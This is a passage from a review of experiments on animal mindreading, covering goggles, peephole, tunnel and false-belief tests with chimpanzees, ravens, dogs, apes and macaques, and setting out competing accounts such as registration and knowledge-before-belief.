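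A sceptic might accept this test and say that the animal is only getting better at tracking line of gaze. Buckner replies that chimpanzees have no need to track line of gaze for its own sake. Another of Povinelli's challenges concerns the stones that chimpanzees choose for cracking nuts. They seem to take account of a stone's weight, but Povinelli suggests that they represent only the effort of lifting it. Buckner admits that his reply is less effective here, because effort matters to a chimpanzee in its own right. A stare can matter in its own right too, as a threat, but this gives the subordinate a reason to care about gaze directed at her, not at a banana.

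Buckner suggests several experiments. One would test whether animals can learn new signs of what others can see, such as sounds or lighting. In another, the subordinate would look into the middle room from two places, seeing the barriers but not the food from the first, and the food but not the barriers from the second. She would never see her rival's eyes. To choose the safe food, she would have to combine the two views. Her success would be hard to explain if she simply perceives line of gaze as a single relation, though she might still work it out from memory.

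A blind rival would separate the two explanations more clearly, because his line of gaze could reach food he cannot see. Buckner asks whether animals could learn that such a rival's gaze is no threat. If a subordinate learned to take food in front of him, and then without further training stopped using silent gestures to get his attention, she would be responding to something closer to sight than to gaze. She would still need some sign that he was blind, perhaps that he bumped into things, and a sceptic could add that sign to the list of cues. Buckner thinks researchers must either say when such a list amounts to representing seeing, or stop arguing about representation and compare more precise models of how the animals choose.

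## Tests that use the animal's own experience, 1998–2024

Chimpanzees spend their lives watching others go for food, so a sceptic can nearly always suggest a rule they might have learned that way. Heyes designed her 1998 test to exclude such explanations. To judge what people could see, the chimpanzees would have to rely on a cue that they understood only from using it themselves and had never connected with anyone else's behaviour.

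### The goggles design

Each chimpanzee first learns to cover its eyes with each of two pairs of goggles, one with red rims and one with blue. It can see through one pair but not the other. The red pair is opaque for half of the animals and the blue pair for the other half, so a general preference for one colour cannot produce the predicted result. From a distance, the pairs visibly differ only in rim colour. The chimpanzees never see anyone else wearing goggles.

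Each chimpanzee then learns, as in Povinelli's knower–guesser test, to follow the trainer who stayed in the room during the hiding. Once it does this reliably, the experimenters occasionally insert a trial in which both trainers stay, the knower wearing the see-through goggles and the guesser the opaque pair. A chimpanzee that applies its own experience of the goggles to the trainers should follow the knower. The experimenters don't consistently reward this choice, so the chimpanzee cannot learn the answer during the test. Povinelli's animals may have done so when the guesser wore a paper bag.

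For a given chimpanzee, the red goggles might be the opaque pair. She has never watched a person in red goggles miss something, so she has no rule about what such people do. The trainers' eyes don't help her either, because both pairs of goggles look alike from the outside. Her only evidence is that she could see nothing when she wore the red pair herself.

A chimpanzee might still avoid the trainer in red goggles because she had found them unpleasant to wear. Heyes planned to use food rewards to make the chimpanzees equally willing to wear both pairs. If that failed, she would replace the goggles with screens in coloured frames.

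Whiten (1998), in *Triangulation, intervening variables, and experience projection*, thought this test was an excellent one for experience projection, the ability that Emery and Clayton later attributed to scrub-jays that had stolen food. But he pointed out that experience projection is only one kind of mindreading. An animal that represents what others see without drawing on its own experience could fail the test.

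Human infants can pass a version of the test. Meltzoff and Brooks (2008) had 18-month-olds wear either an ordinary blindfold or a trick one that looked opaque but that they could see through. An adult wearing a blindfold then turned towards one of two toys. Over four trials, infants gained a point each time they looked first at the same toy as the adult and lost a point each time they looked first at the other. Those who had worn the trick blindfold averaged about one point, and those who had worn the opaque one averaged close to zero. In 2011, Senju and colleagues found that infants of this age also used such experience to predict where a blindfolded adult would later look for a toy. The test therefore does not require much language, although the infants' success does not show that other species would find it equally natural.

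### Chimpanzees with masks and boxes

*The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier attempt with chimpanzees by Vonk and Povinelli, who used buckets with opaque or see-through visors and got a negative result. Karg's team then tried two versions of their own at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island, Uganda.

The first test closely followed the infant experiment. For eight minutes, an experimenter held a mask between a chimpanzee's eyes and various toys and pieces of fruit. The mask contained either an opaque layer or black fly screen, which the chimpanzee could see through when looking straight ahead. The experimenter then held a mask in front of her own face and turned towards an object to her left or right for seven seconds. Her mask was always opaque, whichever kind the chimpanzee had just experienced, so she could not cue the chimpanzee by behaving differently.

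The 25 chimpanzees looked towards the same side as the experimenter on about 60 per cent of trials and towards the other side on about 33 per cent, whichever mask they had experienced. Karg and colleagues suggest that following gaze may be too quick and automatic to reveal what chimpanzees understand. A chimpanzee loses almost nothing by turning to look, even if the other individual cannot see anything there.

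In the second version, the chimpanzee lost the food if it chose the wrong box. The experimenter sat opposite the chimpanzee with a box on either side of her. A screen hid the chimpanzee's approach, but if the experimenter saw a hand reaching into a box, she pulled the food away. In training, both boxes had clear lids and the experimenter turned towards one of them. The chimpanzees had to steal from the other box on at least 10 of 12 trials in two consecutive sessions, and 18 of 19 did so.

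In the main test, one box had an opaque lid and the other a lid of fly screen. While the lids were open, the experimenter moved peanuts behind them, and the chimpanzee could see the peanuts only through the screen. When the lids were closed, both looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, and it could tell them apart only by their position and the colour of a frame. The experimenter could still see through the screen from her side. She faced the middle and looked down, so her posture gave no clue.

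The chimpanzees chose the opaque box on about 56 per cent of trials, or 13 to 14 out of 24, which was significantly more than the 12 expected by chance (P = 0.036). Their choices did not improve between sessions, which counts against the idea that they learned during the test which box was safe. They did no better when the second lid was visibly transparent, so their low scores were probably not due to having to remember the screen. Melis's chimpanzees had shown a similar preference, 57 per cent, for reaching through an opaque tunnel.

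When the experimenter left the room, the chimpanzees had no preference for the opaque lid. But Karg and colleagues ran this control only with a transparent lid as the alternative, not the fly screen, so it does not rule out a slight preference for an opaque lid over a screen when chimpanzees are alone.

The result with the experimenter present also has a simpler explanation. A chimpanzee nervous near a competitor might reach into whichever box it remembers as better covered, without considering what the competitor can see. Heyes's original design would avoid this problem, because the chimpanzee chooses between two people's advice and has no reason to look for cover.

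### Ravens and the peephole

Ravens, like jays, hide food and steal from each other. In an experiment that Bugnyar published in 2011, a raven watched a person bury cheese in two places, each time with a different rival in view. When the raven later faced one of these rivals, it tended to go first to the cheese that rival had seen buried. This preference disappeared if a curtain had blocked the rivals' view of the burying, even though the rivals were still visible through a window.

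Heyes considered this the best experiment on animal mindreading since 1990, but she also had a submentalising explanation for it. Seeing a rival again might remind the raven where the cheese went when that rival was last there. The curtain would weaken the reminder, because the rival would have looked different then.

In their next experiment, reported in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (2016), Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner left out the visible rival. They used two adjoining rooms and either opened or covered the windows between them. When the windows were open and another raven was next door, the ravens buried their food faster and returned less often to improve the hiding places than when the windows were covered. This makes sense because ravens notice when another bird touches something, so a bird that keeps adjusting its cache draws attention to it.

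The experimenters then added two-centimetre peepholes to the window covers. A person in the next room called a raven's name, showed it a piece of cheese through a peephole and buried the cheese while the raven watched. The raven could then come in and look for it. To pass, it had to find the cheese within 30 seconds twice in a row on two consecutive days. Nine of the ten ravens passed, and the tenth was afraid of the peepholes. None of them had seen another raven use a peephole.

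For the test, the experimenters covered the windows, opened one peephole and gave the raven food. The room next door was empty, but a hidden loudspeaker played the calls and wingbeats of another raven. The team had recorded the calls while that bird was behind covered windows and could not see the subject. Each raven had two trials. If a raven had learned from its own spying that birds can see through a peephole, it should behave as if the unseen rival might be watching.

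The ravens finished their caches faster than they had with covered windows and no open peephole (P = 0.012), and returned to improve them less often (P = 0.024). All nine birds were faster on average, since the test statistic for speed is the largest that nine birds can produce. Bugnyar and colleagues found no significant difference between these trials and the ones with open windows. But the evidence that the ravens were equally fast in both is weaker, because the P value of 0.08 had been adjusted for three comparisons and would otherwise have been about 0.03.

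The ravens did not seem to work out where the rival could see. An open peephole gave a view of only part of the room, but they did not significantly favour the hidden part, placing an average of 2.78 caches there and 1.78 in view (P = 0.297). Emery and Clayton saw this as an important weakness, since a bird that knows a rival may be watching has an obvious reason to hide food where the rival cannot see it. Bugnyar and colleagues accept that it may reveal a limit to the ravens' abilities, but note that predicting the view through a peephole is difficult and might challenge adult humans too.

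Emery and Clayton also complained that the experimenters had chosen the two measures after seeing how the ravens behaved, and that neither reflects a typical way of protecting food. The first complaint is only partly fair. The team did choose measures on which the ravens' behavior had differed between open and covered windows, but they based the choice on trials from before the peepholes came into use.

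A more serious problem is that the ravens might have found the recorded sounds strange and become cautious. When the peepholes were closed, the sounds came from live ravens, so no trial combined recorded sounds with closed peepholes. Bugnyar and colleagues reply that strange noises should have made the ravens more cautious in general, but the birds cached readily and still went back to look at their caches, only touching them less often. The virtual scrub-jay does not explain this result either, because stress makes it cache more and return more often.

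Emery and Clayton suggested improving the experiment by placing the peepholes higher, so that the caching bird could not notice that the next room was empty. They also suggested playing the sounds either from beside the peephole or from the back of the room, where a rival would be unable to see through the peephole.

The peephole is also a less unusual cue than Heyes's goggles, because an opening is still visible when the raven has to act. The ravens already knew about windows and could have treated the peephole as a small one. In 2014, Heyes had proposed giving ravens two screens that looked the same from a distance except for the colour of their borders. The ravens would use both screens to learn which one was transparent, and would later see rivals behind them. A raven in that test could not tell what the rival saw by looking for an opening.

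### Dogs and the tunnels

Dogs are good at distinguishing people who can see them from people who cannot when the evidence is in front of them, such as a person's eyes, a barrier or a dark room. Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer*, tested whether dogs could also do this using only their memory of what they themselves had seen.

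The experimenters put two tunnels, one blue and one yellow, across the middle of a room. One had a transparent screen inside and the other an opaque one. The dogs learned about the screens on one side of the room, then moved to the other side, where they could see the tunnels but not the screens. To check what the dogs remembered, an experimenter hid behind the barrier and made chopping noises. Of the 32 dogs that went on to the test, 23 first approached the tunnel that would let them see her (P = 0.020). The experimenters excluded five other dogs that had failed to look through that tunnel in two attempts.

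The dogs therefore knew, as a group, which tunnel they could see through. In the test, the experimenter knelt where the dogs had stood earlier and looked towards a bucket at the far end of one tunnel. She could see the bucket through the transparent screen but not through the opaque one. The dogs looked first in the same direction as the experimenter on 60 per cent of trials. Which screen she faced had no significant effect on how often they did this (P = 0.715) or on which bucket they approached first (P = 0.073).

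Lonardo and colleagues also tested whether the dogs looked for similar amounts of time in the two conditions, and found that any difference was probably too small to matter by a standard they had set. This is more informative than failing to find an effect. However, the experimenter had put down both buckets herself, so even a mindreading dog could have thought she was looking towards a bucket she knew was there.

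Sixty other dogs took part in a competitive version. The experimenter forbade them to eat food on two plates, one in front of each tunnel, and then hid behind a curtain between the tunnels. A dog that used its memory of the screens to judge what she could see should have taken the food by the opaque tunnel first. The dogs showed no preference, and they chose no differently when she left the room (P = 0.773). They did wait longer before stealing when she was behind the curtain than when she had left.

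The dogs may have had little reason to choose carefully, though. Nothing happened to a dog that took the food the experimenter could see, and most dogs ate both pieces. They might also have realised that the curtain would make it hard for her to stop them. Lonardo and colleagues suggest repeating the experiments with the screens in plain view. If the dogs still took no account of what the experimenter could see, the problem would probably be motivation. If they did take account of it, they more likely cannot apply their own experience to her.

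Even then, Whiten's point would apply, and dogs might represent seeing in some other way. But the dogs failed once the usual cues were gone, which fits the idea that dogs had passed earlier tests by using cues. The chimpanzees in Karg's gaze-following test had also failed, and the same team found a small effect in a competitive task, so comparing species from so few experiments is risky.

### What an animal could learn from the goggles

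Andrews objected in 2005 that even if chimpanzees passed Heyes's original test, they might have learned what a wearer of the goggles can do rather than what the wearer can see. A chimpanzee in opaque goggles cannot find food or avoid obstacles. She could expect a person in the same goggles to be just as helpless, and ignore that person's advice, without having a concept of seeing.

Karg and colleagues consider a version of this objection in which the chimpanzees learn that one lid is "able to be seen through". They reply that the chimpanzees must still learn how the lids affect the chimpanzees themselves and apply this to another individual. Lonardo and colleagues add that a one-way barrier is opaque or transparent only for a viewer in a particular position, so an animal that understands this already knows something about viewers.

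These replies show that the animal would have to connect itself with others, but not that it must be thinking about sight. Testing what else the chimpanzee expects might help. Opaque goggles do not affect hearing, so an animal that understood their effect should stop gesturing silently to a person wearing them but keep calling. If it expected the person to be helpless in general, it would have no particular reason to call.

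Lurz raises a different objection, based on line of gaze. When a chimpanzee looks through the see-through goggles, she may notice only that there is a clear line between her eyes and the things around her, and that the opaque goggles break it. She could then assume the opaque goggles also break a trainer's line of gaze, and predict the trainer's behaviour as she always has. Gergely Csibra had made a similar point about Heyes's proposal in 1998. As Karg and colleagues explain, he thought an animal could understand seeing, even its own, as a physical relation between eyes and objects without understanding that seeing gives the viewer a picture of the world. Povinelli's group has likewise argued that the ravens in the peephole experiment could have reasoned about objects, barriers and geometry alone.

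Karg and colleagues answer that a chimpanzee using line of gaze in their experiment would have to imagine the closed screen from the experimenter's position, because the screen looked opaque from the chimpanzee's own. Children who understand that something looks different from another position also tend to pass false-belief tests. But the chimpanzee could instead remember that lines of gaze can pass through the screen and apply this fact to the experimenter, without imagining how the screen looks to anyone.

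A successful goggles test would therefore rule out explanations in which the animal relies only on what it has learned by watching others. It would also make many submentalising explanations unlikely, since nothing about the goggles draws the animal's attention to the right answer or reminds it of a previous reward. The remaining cue-based explanations require the animal to discover an invisible property for itself and then apply it to another individual. Doing so is a considerable achievement and much closer to what Heyes was looking for than a rule about faces or barriers, but it does not settle whether the property concerns seeing or only lines of gaze. The results so far are less decisive than the design. Chimpanzees showed a small preference, ravens showed a clearer one with a less unusual cue, and dogs showed none. In 2019, Kano and colleagues combined the method with a false-belief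 test for apes.

Lurz and Krachun (2019), in *Experience-Projection Methods in Theory-of-Mind Research*, concluded that such methods "may be capable of resolving" the dispute between mindreading and cue use. They and their colleagues had already tried to use a mirror to separate seeing from line of gaze. A person who turns away from a chimpanzee has no direct line of gaze to it but can still see it in a mirror. A chimpanzee that has used mirrors itself could understand this, whereas one that relies on direct lines of gaze should treat the person as unable to see it.

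Lurz, Krachun and colleagues (2018), in *Chimpanzees gesture to humans in mirrors*, counted how often chimpanzees made visual gestures at a person. The chimpanzees made significantly more when the person could see them than when the person could not, even if the person had turned away and could see them only in the mirror. This result directly challenges the simplest line-of-gaze account. Defenders of that account would have to say that chimpanzees also recognise lines of gaze reflected by mirrors, which is possible but looks like an attempt to save the theory.

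However, if a person can see a chimpanzee's eyes in a mirror, the chimpanzee can also see the person's eyes, because light travels the same path in both directions. The chimpanzee might gesture simply because it sees a face looking at it. Povinelli and Eddy's chimpanzees had often ignored people's eyes when begging, but chimpanzees in other experiments were more sensitive to them. Having the person wear Heyes's goggles in front of the mirror could remove the cue from the eyes, since the chimpanzee would then have to remember which pair it could see through.

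## Tests of false belief in apes and monkeys, 2008–2026

By 2008 the feeding contests had persuaded many researchers that chimpanzees keep track of what a rival has seen. It was less clear whether chimpanzees could recognize that a rival was mistaken. In experiments by Hare and colleagues, subordinate chimpanzees had won more food from misinformed dominants, but they would have done the same if they had merely thought the dominants were ignorant. Two later experiments, one with chimpanzees and one with monkeys, seemed to show the limits of the animals' understanding.

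### Knowledge without belief

In 2008, Kaminski and colleagues had pairs of chimpanzees sit on opposite sides of a table and take turns choosing from three cups. In their first study, an experimenter put food under two of the cups. The subject saw both pieces being hidden, but a screen kept her competitor from seeing one of them. If he chose first, out of her sight, he would probably take the piece he knew about, so she should choose the other one. If she chose first, both pieces were still there and she could choose either.

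The ten chimpanzees took the piece the competitor had not seen on 59 per cent of trials when they chose second and 50 per cent when they chose first (P = 0.007), excluding trials on which they picked the empty cup. The effect is small. They also picked the empty cup more often when they chose second, on 15 trials instead of 5, so some may have avoided the cup the competitor had probably emptied without remembering where the other food was. But the difference between the two orders is hard to explain if chimpanzees simply avoid any food that a rival has stared at, because they would then have avoided it whether they chose first or second.

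The second study added a test of false belief. Both chimpanzees watched the experimenter put a piece of banana under one of the cups. The experimenter then picked up the banana and either put it back or moved it to another cup, sometimes with a screen blocking the competitor's view. The competitor again chose first, out of the subject's sight. The subject could then try a cup on the table or settle for a piece of apple that was always available beside her.

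Suppose the competitor missed this last step. If the banana went back under the same cup, he is still right about where it is and will probably take it. If it moved, he will pick an empty cup and leave the banana behind. A subject who understands this should be more willing to try for the banana after a move. Six-year-old children, playing for toys, showed this pattern (P = 0.027). The eight chimpanzees tried for the banana more often when the competitor had missed the last step than when he had watched it (P = 0.006), but whether the banana had moved made no difference, so they treated a competitor who was still right about its location like one who was wrong.

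Kaminski and colleagues could not say why the chimpanzees ignored the move. Chimpanzees may be unable to represent beliefs, or they may be able to but find it too hard to ignore where the food really is. Children may need years of conversation to develop the ability. The game was demanding, since three-year-olds did not even take account of whether the competitor had been watching. But the chimpanzees did, so the game's general difficulty does not explain why they ignored the move.

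Monkeys seemed to have a similar limit. In *Monkeys represent others' knowledge but not their beliefs*, Marticorena, Ruiz and colleagues (2011) tested rhesus monkeys by measuring how long they looked at an event, since monkeys, like human infants, tend to look longer at things they did not expect. Yale Scientific's *Monkeys and Beliefs* describes the apparatus as a small stage with a box at each end and a plastic lemon that rolled between them on a track. When the experimenter had watched the lemon roll into one box, the monkeys looked longer if she then did not search there.

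In the false-belief version, she saw the lemon enter one box, and then a screen blocked her view while it rolled into the other. The monkeys now looked equally long whichever box she searched. In a similar test, 15-month-old human infants had looked longer when a person with a false belief searched the correct place. The monkeys were not simply relying on their own view of where the lemon was, or they would have expected her to search there. They seemed to notice that she had missed something, but drew no conclusion about where she would look.

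### Reading predictions from eye movements

In most earlier tests, an ape could show that it understood a false belief only by choosing correctly, usually with food at stake. Testing anticipatory looking is less demanding. People and apes tend to look at the place where they expect something to happen, and an infrared eye tracker can record where they look. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra used this method to argue that two-year-olds expect others to act on false beliefs, although children usually fail the spoken test until they are about four.

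Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, made films for apes on the same plan. Forty apes in Germany and Japan (19 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 7 orangutans) watched them while sipping juice. In one film, a person dressed as King Kong hits a man on the back and hides in one of two haystacks. The man fetches a stick, walks up between the haystacks and strikes the one where King Kong is hiding. The apes saw this happen once with each haystack, and then saw one of two test versions:

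- In the *seen-move* version, the man watches King Kong hide in one haystack and switch to the other. He goes indoors for his stick, and King Kong runs away. The man should search the haystack King Kong switched to.
- In the *missed-move* version, the man goes indoors after King Kong enters the first haystack. King Kong then switches to the other one and runs away. The man should search the haystack King Kong started in.

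The films ended before the man struck either haystack, so the apes never learned what a mistaken person does. The test measured which haystack an ape looked at first during the 4.5 seconds as the man walked forward. King Kong had gone by then, so his real position could not attract the ape's gaze to either haystack. An ape that always looked where King Kong had last hidden would pass the seen-move version and fail the missed-move version, and an ape that always looked at his first hiding place would do the reverse. The man wore a cap and kept his eyes on a marker midway between the haystacks. Twelve people who watched only his approach could not guess which haystack he was heading for.

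Ten apes looked at neither haystack. Of the other 30, 20 looked first at the haystack where the man believed King Kong to be and 10 at the other. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten by chance (P = 0.098). In a second film, King Kong stole a stone from the man and hid it in one of two boxes. Of the 22 apes that looked at a box while the man reached towards the boxes, 17 looked first at the one where he believed the stone to be (P = 0.016).

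Krupenye and colleagues then pooled the results of the 29 apes that had seen both films. These apes looked first at the correct place significantly more often overall (P = 0.001), and in the seen-move version (P = 0.046) and the missed-move version (P = 0.031) separately. Pooling strengthened a weak result and allowed a better test of whether apes succeed in both versions, which the argument requires. Each film alone had too few looks to test this well.

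The pooled analysis left out 11 apes in Japan. Five of them had looked at neither box in the second film, which the experimenters thought was too long. The experimenters treated those trials as a pilot and split the film over two days for the apes in Leipzig. They also repeated the haystack film, showing each ape the version it had not seen before. This time 19 looked first at the correct haystack and 12 at the other, a difference in the predicted direction but not a significant one (P = 0.28).

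Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, called the study a crucial step forward but noted that about a quarter of the apes had dropped out of the analysis because they looked at neither place. He thought the remaining apes might have been too few to reveal differences between species or between the two versions.

If the apes had thought the man was merely ignorant, they would have had no reason to expect him at one haystack rather than the other. This is the main advance on the 2008 study. Krupenye and colleagues admit, however, that apes could succeed by following the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. A sceptic can restate this rule in terms of line of gaze. Krupenye and colleagues reply that such a rule does not easily explain apes' other behaviour.

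### The green shirt

In 2017, Heyes proposed that submentalising could explain the results instead. The man in the second film wears a bright green shirt, and apes may have remembered seeing the green patch, the stone and a particular box together. When the green patch reappeared, it could have reminded them of that box and drawn their eyes to it. To test this, Heyes suggested replacing the characters with objects to see whether apes still looked at the same box.

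In *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) tested 43 apes with a green semicircle in place of the man and a grey triangle in place of King Kong. The stone moved between the boxes as before. The apes followed the main events closely, but only 22 looked at a box when the semicircle returned. Of these, 14 looked first at the box that had held the stone when the semicircle was last there, and eight looked first at the other (P = 0.28).

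Krupenye and colleagues found no evidence for Heyes's explanation, but they did not rule it out. With the man on screen, 17 of 22 apes had looked first at the predicted box. With the semicircle, 14 of 22 did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The apes may also have found the shapes dull and looked at the boxes less for that reason, even if they remembered which one held the stone. The control would have been more informative if the apes had looked at the boxes as often as before but without preferring either one.

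### A screen that might be see-through

The goggles design provided a better control. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues applied it to 47 apes in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). An experimenter wheeled a large screen of white cloth in front of each ape and spent about five minutes showing the ape objects beside and behind it. About half of the apes had a screen they could see through from close up, and the others had an opaque one that looked the same from a distance.

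All the apes then watched the same version of the story about the stone, in which the man ducked behind a white screen instead of leaving. While he was behind it, King Kong moved the stone to the other box and then took it away. An ape that had learned the screen was opaque should expect the man to reach for the box where he had last seen the stone. An ape that had looked through the screen should think he had watched everything and knew both boxes were empty, so it would have no reason to expect him to reach for either.

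The two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first (P = 0.46). Kano and colleagues also compared how long each ape looked at each box during the man's six-second reach. They used the score (*T* − *D*)/(*T* + *D*), where *T* is the time spent looking at the box where he had last seen the stone and *D* is the time spent looking at the other. A score of 0 means equal time, and 0.5 means *T* was three times *D*. The apes that knew the screen as opaque had higher scores than those that had seen through it (P = 0.033). Scores were significantly above zero in the first group (P = 0.019) but not in the second (P = 0.42).

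Both groups of apes saw the same film, so a green shirt that jogged their memories, or any rule that relied only on what was visible on the screen, should have affected both groups. Heyes had suggested, about a similar study of infants, that infants who had seen through the barrier might find it less distracting and pay more attention to the object's removal. Kano and colleagues checked for this and found that the two groups of apes had watched the barrier and the boxes for similar amounts of time.

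The study's evidence is weaker than its design. Seventeen of the 47 apes looked at neither box, which left 13 in one group and 17 in the other. The effect also appeared only in looking times, not in first looks. In 2016, first looks had been the main measure, and looking times had shown no significant preference in the haystack film. Kano and colleagues argue that looking times are less affected by noise because they cover a longer period. This is reasonable, but the result would be more convincing if the same measure had shown the effect throughout.

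Kano and colleagues accept that Lurz's objection to the goggles design also applies here, because the apes could have learned only whether the screen blocks a line of gaze. They add that apes might represent registration, a simple record of where the man last encountered the stone, rather than a belief in the full human sense.

### When other laboratories tested infants

Kano and colleagues chose the missed-move version because of replication problems in the research on children. Other laboratories that repeated Southgate and colleagues' test with infants and adults generally reproduced the result in the seen-move version but not in the missed-move version. In the missed-move version, some found that participants looked at both places equally, while others found that they looked more at the wrong place.

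One possible reason is that people tend to look where an object was just before it disappeared. The agent should search there in the seen-move version but in the other place in the missed-move version, so participants would seem to understand false beliefs only in the seen-move version. If this is right, the successes in that version are poor evidence that infants attribute beliefs.

The same habit of looking at the last hiding place cannot explain what the apes did. Over both films and the repeat of the haystack film, the apes' first looks were correct in 29 of 40 cases in the seen-move version and 27 of 43 in the missed-move version. These totals are only a rough guide because they count many apes more than once. The margin was slimmer in the missed-move version, and in the repeat the apes split 8 to 7. But that habit would have put them well below half in that version, and the apes that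 had experienced Kano's screen as opaque also favoured the correct box in a missed-move film.

The replications weaken one argument for crediting apes with an understanding of belief, which is that apes pass a test that shows this understanding in infants. If infants do not reliably pass the test, the comparison adds little support to the ape results. Adults understand false beliefs, yet they too failed to show it reliably in the missed-move version, so failing a test of this kind is only weak evidence that a species lacks the ability.

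Kano and colleagues suggest that apes may have done better because the films were dramatic enough to keep them guessing what the man would do next, and because apes are less likely than people to keep staring at one spot. Either explanation could be true, but the ape results may also weaken when others repeat the experiments. Much the same team made all of these ape films, and most of the apes in the 2019 experiment had also taken part in the original.

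### Helping a person who is mistaken

*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) provides a different kind of evidence, from a test in which apes had to act. The researchers first taught 34 apes to unlock two boxes. A man then put an object in one box. An assistant moved it to the other and locked both, either while the man watched or while he was out of the room. The man tugged at the box he had first used, which was now empty, and failed to open it. He then pushed both boxes within the ape's reach.

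If the man trying to open the empty box had not seen the object being moved, he was presumably looking for it, and the apes could help by unlocking the box that now held it. If he had watched the move, he knew the box was empty and must have wanted to open it for some other reason. The apes unlocked the box with the object on 76.5 per cent of trials when he had missed the move and 53.1 per cent when he had watched it (P = 0.015). They got a grape whichever box they opened, and their choices did not change over the six trials, so they did not learn the answer during the test.

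The apes might have reasoned only that a man who doesn't know where his object is must be looking for it. In a second study with 29 of the same apes, Buttelmann and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the man handed the object to the assistant and left before she put it anywhere. He came back with no particular belief about either box and tugged at the empty one. The apes opened the box with the object on 50.1 per cent of trials when he was ignorant, compared with 72.0 per cent when he had a false belief (P = 0.027).

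The rule that people look for things where they last saw them could also explain this result, but the apes would have to apply it in reverse, working out what the man wanted from where he was searching. The experiment usefully complements the films because an ape could not succeed just by looking or going where it expected him to search.

The evidence is weakest in the condition where the man knew the box was empty. The apes should have helped him open it, as 18-month-old infants had done in the same test, but they chose between the boxes at random. Buttelmann and colleagues think that apes may find it hard to see why anyone would want to open an empty box. The assistant's manner may also have affected the results. She moved the object "sneakily" in the false-belief condition of the first study, with furtive looks at the door, and was sneaky again in the false-belief condition of the second.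 The procedure for the other conditions does not include this behaviour. Her sneakiness could have made the object seem more important to the apes, whatever the man believed.

If apes do understand something about false beliefs, their failure in so many earlier tests needs explaining. Buttelmann and colleagues point out that in those tests the apes had to work out someone's belief to get food. The prospect of food may have distracted them or made it harder to resist the obvious choice. In the helping task they got a grape regardless, and when watching the films they had nothing to win.

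### Macaques again

In 2020, Hayashi and colleagues reported that macaques also pass an anticipatory-looking test. The monkeys tended to look towards the place where an agent in a film should search if he acted on his false belief. The researchers then silenced neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area near the midline at the front of the brain that is often active when people think about others' minds. They did this by giving the neurons an engineered receptor that shuts them down when the monkey receives a particular drug. The monkeys then lost their bias towards that place, although they could still follow visible targets with their eyes and look towards remembered ones.

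This shows that the bias depends on more than the ability to move the eyes and remember locations. It does not show what the silenced neurons represent. They might help the monkey predict actions from an agent's beliefs, or from a record of where the object was when the agent last had a line of gaze to it.

Hayashi and colleagues' result also conflicts with the lemon experiment and with *The Origins of Belief Representation*, in which Martin and Santos (2013) found that rhesus monkeys do not automatically represent others' beliefs. Part of the explanation may be that the lemon experiment measured how monkeys react after someone has acted, whereas Hayashi and colleagues measured where monkeys look before the person acts.

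The monkeys in the lemon experiment might have had an expectation about which of two boxes the person would search that was too weak to affect how long they looked. To test this, Royka, Horschler, Bargmann and Santos later added a third box that played no part in the hiding. Someone who saw food go into one box has no reason to search a box that never held any, so even a monkey with only a rough idea of her belief should be surprised if she does. The monkeys passed a closely matched control, but when the person had a false belief, they did not seem to expect her to avoid the third box.

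Royka, Horschler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring the evolutionary roots of theory of mind* that errors of this kind reveal a limit on what primates can represent. On their interpretation, a monkey tracks what another individual is aware of only until the scene changes out of that individual's sight. The monkey then has no record of what the other was aware of before, so it has no basis for predicting a mistake.

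## Knowledge, ignorance and informing others, 2009–2026

If monkeys lose track of what a person is aware of whenever something changes out of her sight, they understand more about her than an animal that relies only on cues would, but less than a human adult would. Several researchers have described intermediate ways of representing other minds. Each would lead to different mistakes, so an animal's mistakes may help show which, if any, it uses.

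### Three intermediate accounts

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed the concept of registration in 2009, in *Do Humans Have Two Systems to Track Beliefs and Belief-Like States?* A registration links an agent, an object and a place. A rival registers a banana under the left bucket if he last encountered it there, where "encountered" means roughly that it was nearby and nothing blocked his view. An observer who represents this will expect him to act as if the banana were still there, even if someone has since moved it. She can therefore pass an ordinary false-belief test without thinking of him as taking something to be true. The apes that watched the King Kong films could also have succeeded by tracking registrations.

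Tracking registrations fails to predict behaviour when somebody is mistaken about which object is which. Suppose a fruit is red on one side and green on the other, and a rival wants only red fruit. He sees its red side as it goes behind the left bag. The fruit turns round out of his sight, and he sees its green side as it moves to the right bag. He thinks there are two fruits and will look for the red one on the left. But he last encountered this fruit on the right, so an observer who saw it turn and who tracks only registrations will wrongly expect him to go right.

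In 2016, Alia Martin and Laurie Santos proposed a more limited ability, which they called an awareness relation. As Horschler and colleagues explain, it links another agent to a fact that the observer takes to be true. The link is either on or off, and if the fact changes while the agent is not watching, it goes off and nothing replaces it. The observer can predict what a knowledgeable agent will do, but she does not represent agents as ignorant or mistaken, so she has no expectation about what they will do when they are.

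This account predicts that if food moves and comes straight back while a rival is not looking, the link will break even though he is still right about where the food is. The chimpanzees in Kaminski and colleagues' 2008 study behaved this way, treating their competitor the same whether the experimenter had moved the banana or only lifted it and put it back. However, Martin and Santos proposed awareness relations eight years later, so the study was not a test of their idea.

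*Knowledge before Belief* (2021), by Jonathan Phillips, Martin, Santos and others, argues that representing knowledge is more basic than representing belief. Philosophers have often defined knowledge as a true belief that meets some further condition, which suggests that nobody could grasp knowledge without first grasping belief. The paper argues that animals and young children can represent what others know without representing beliefs. Such an observer should fail to predict what someone will do when that person's belief is false or is true only by luck.

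An observer who represents others' knowledge can also use a better-informed companion as a guide. An awareness relation, strictly understood, would not allow this, because the observer can link the companion only to facts she herself already knows.

The accounts lead to different expectations about a rival who has watched food go into one of two boxes and then missed what happened next:

| What the observer represents | The food came out and went back | The food moved to the other box |
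|---|---|---|
| Awareness relations | No expectation | No expectation |
| Knowledge and ignorance | He will choose the right box, if he still counts as knowing | He will guess |
| Registrations | He will choose the right box | He will choose the old box |
| Beliefs | He will choose the right box | He will choose the old box |

### Expecting a guess, or expecting nothing

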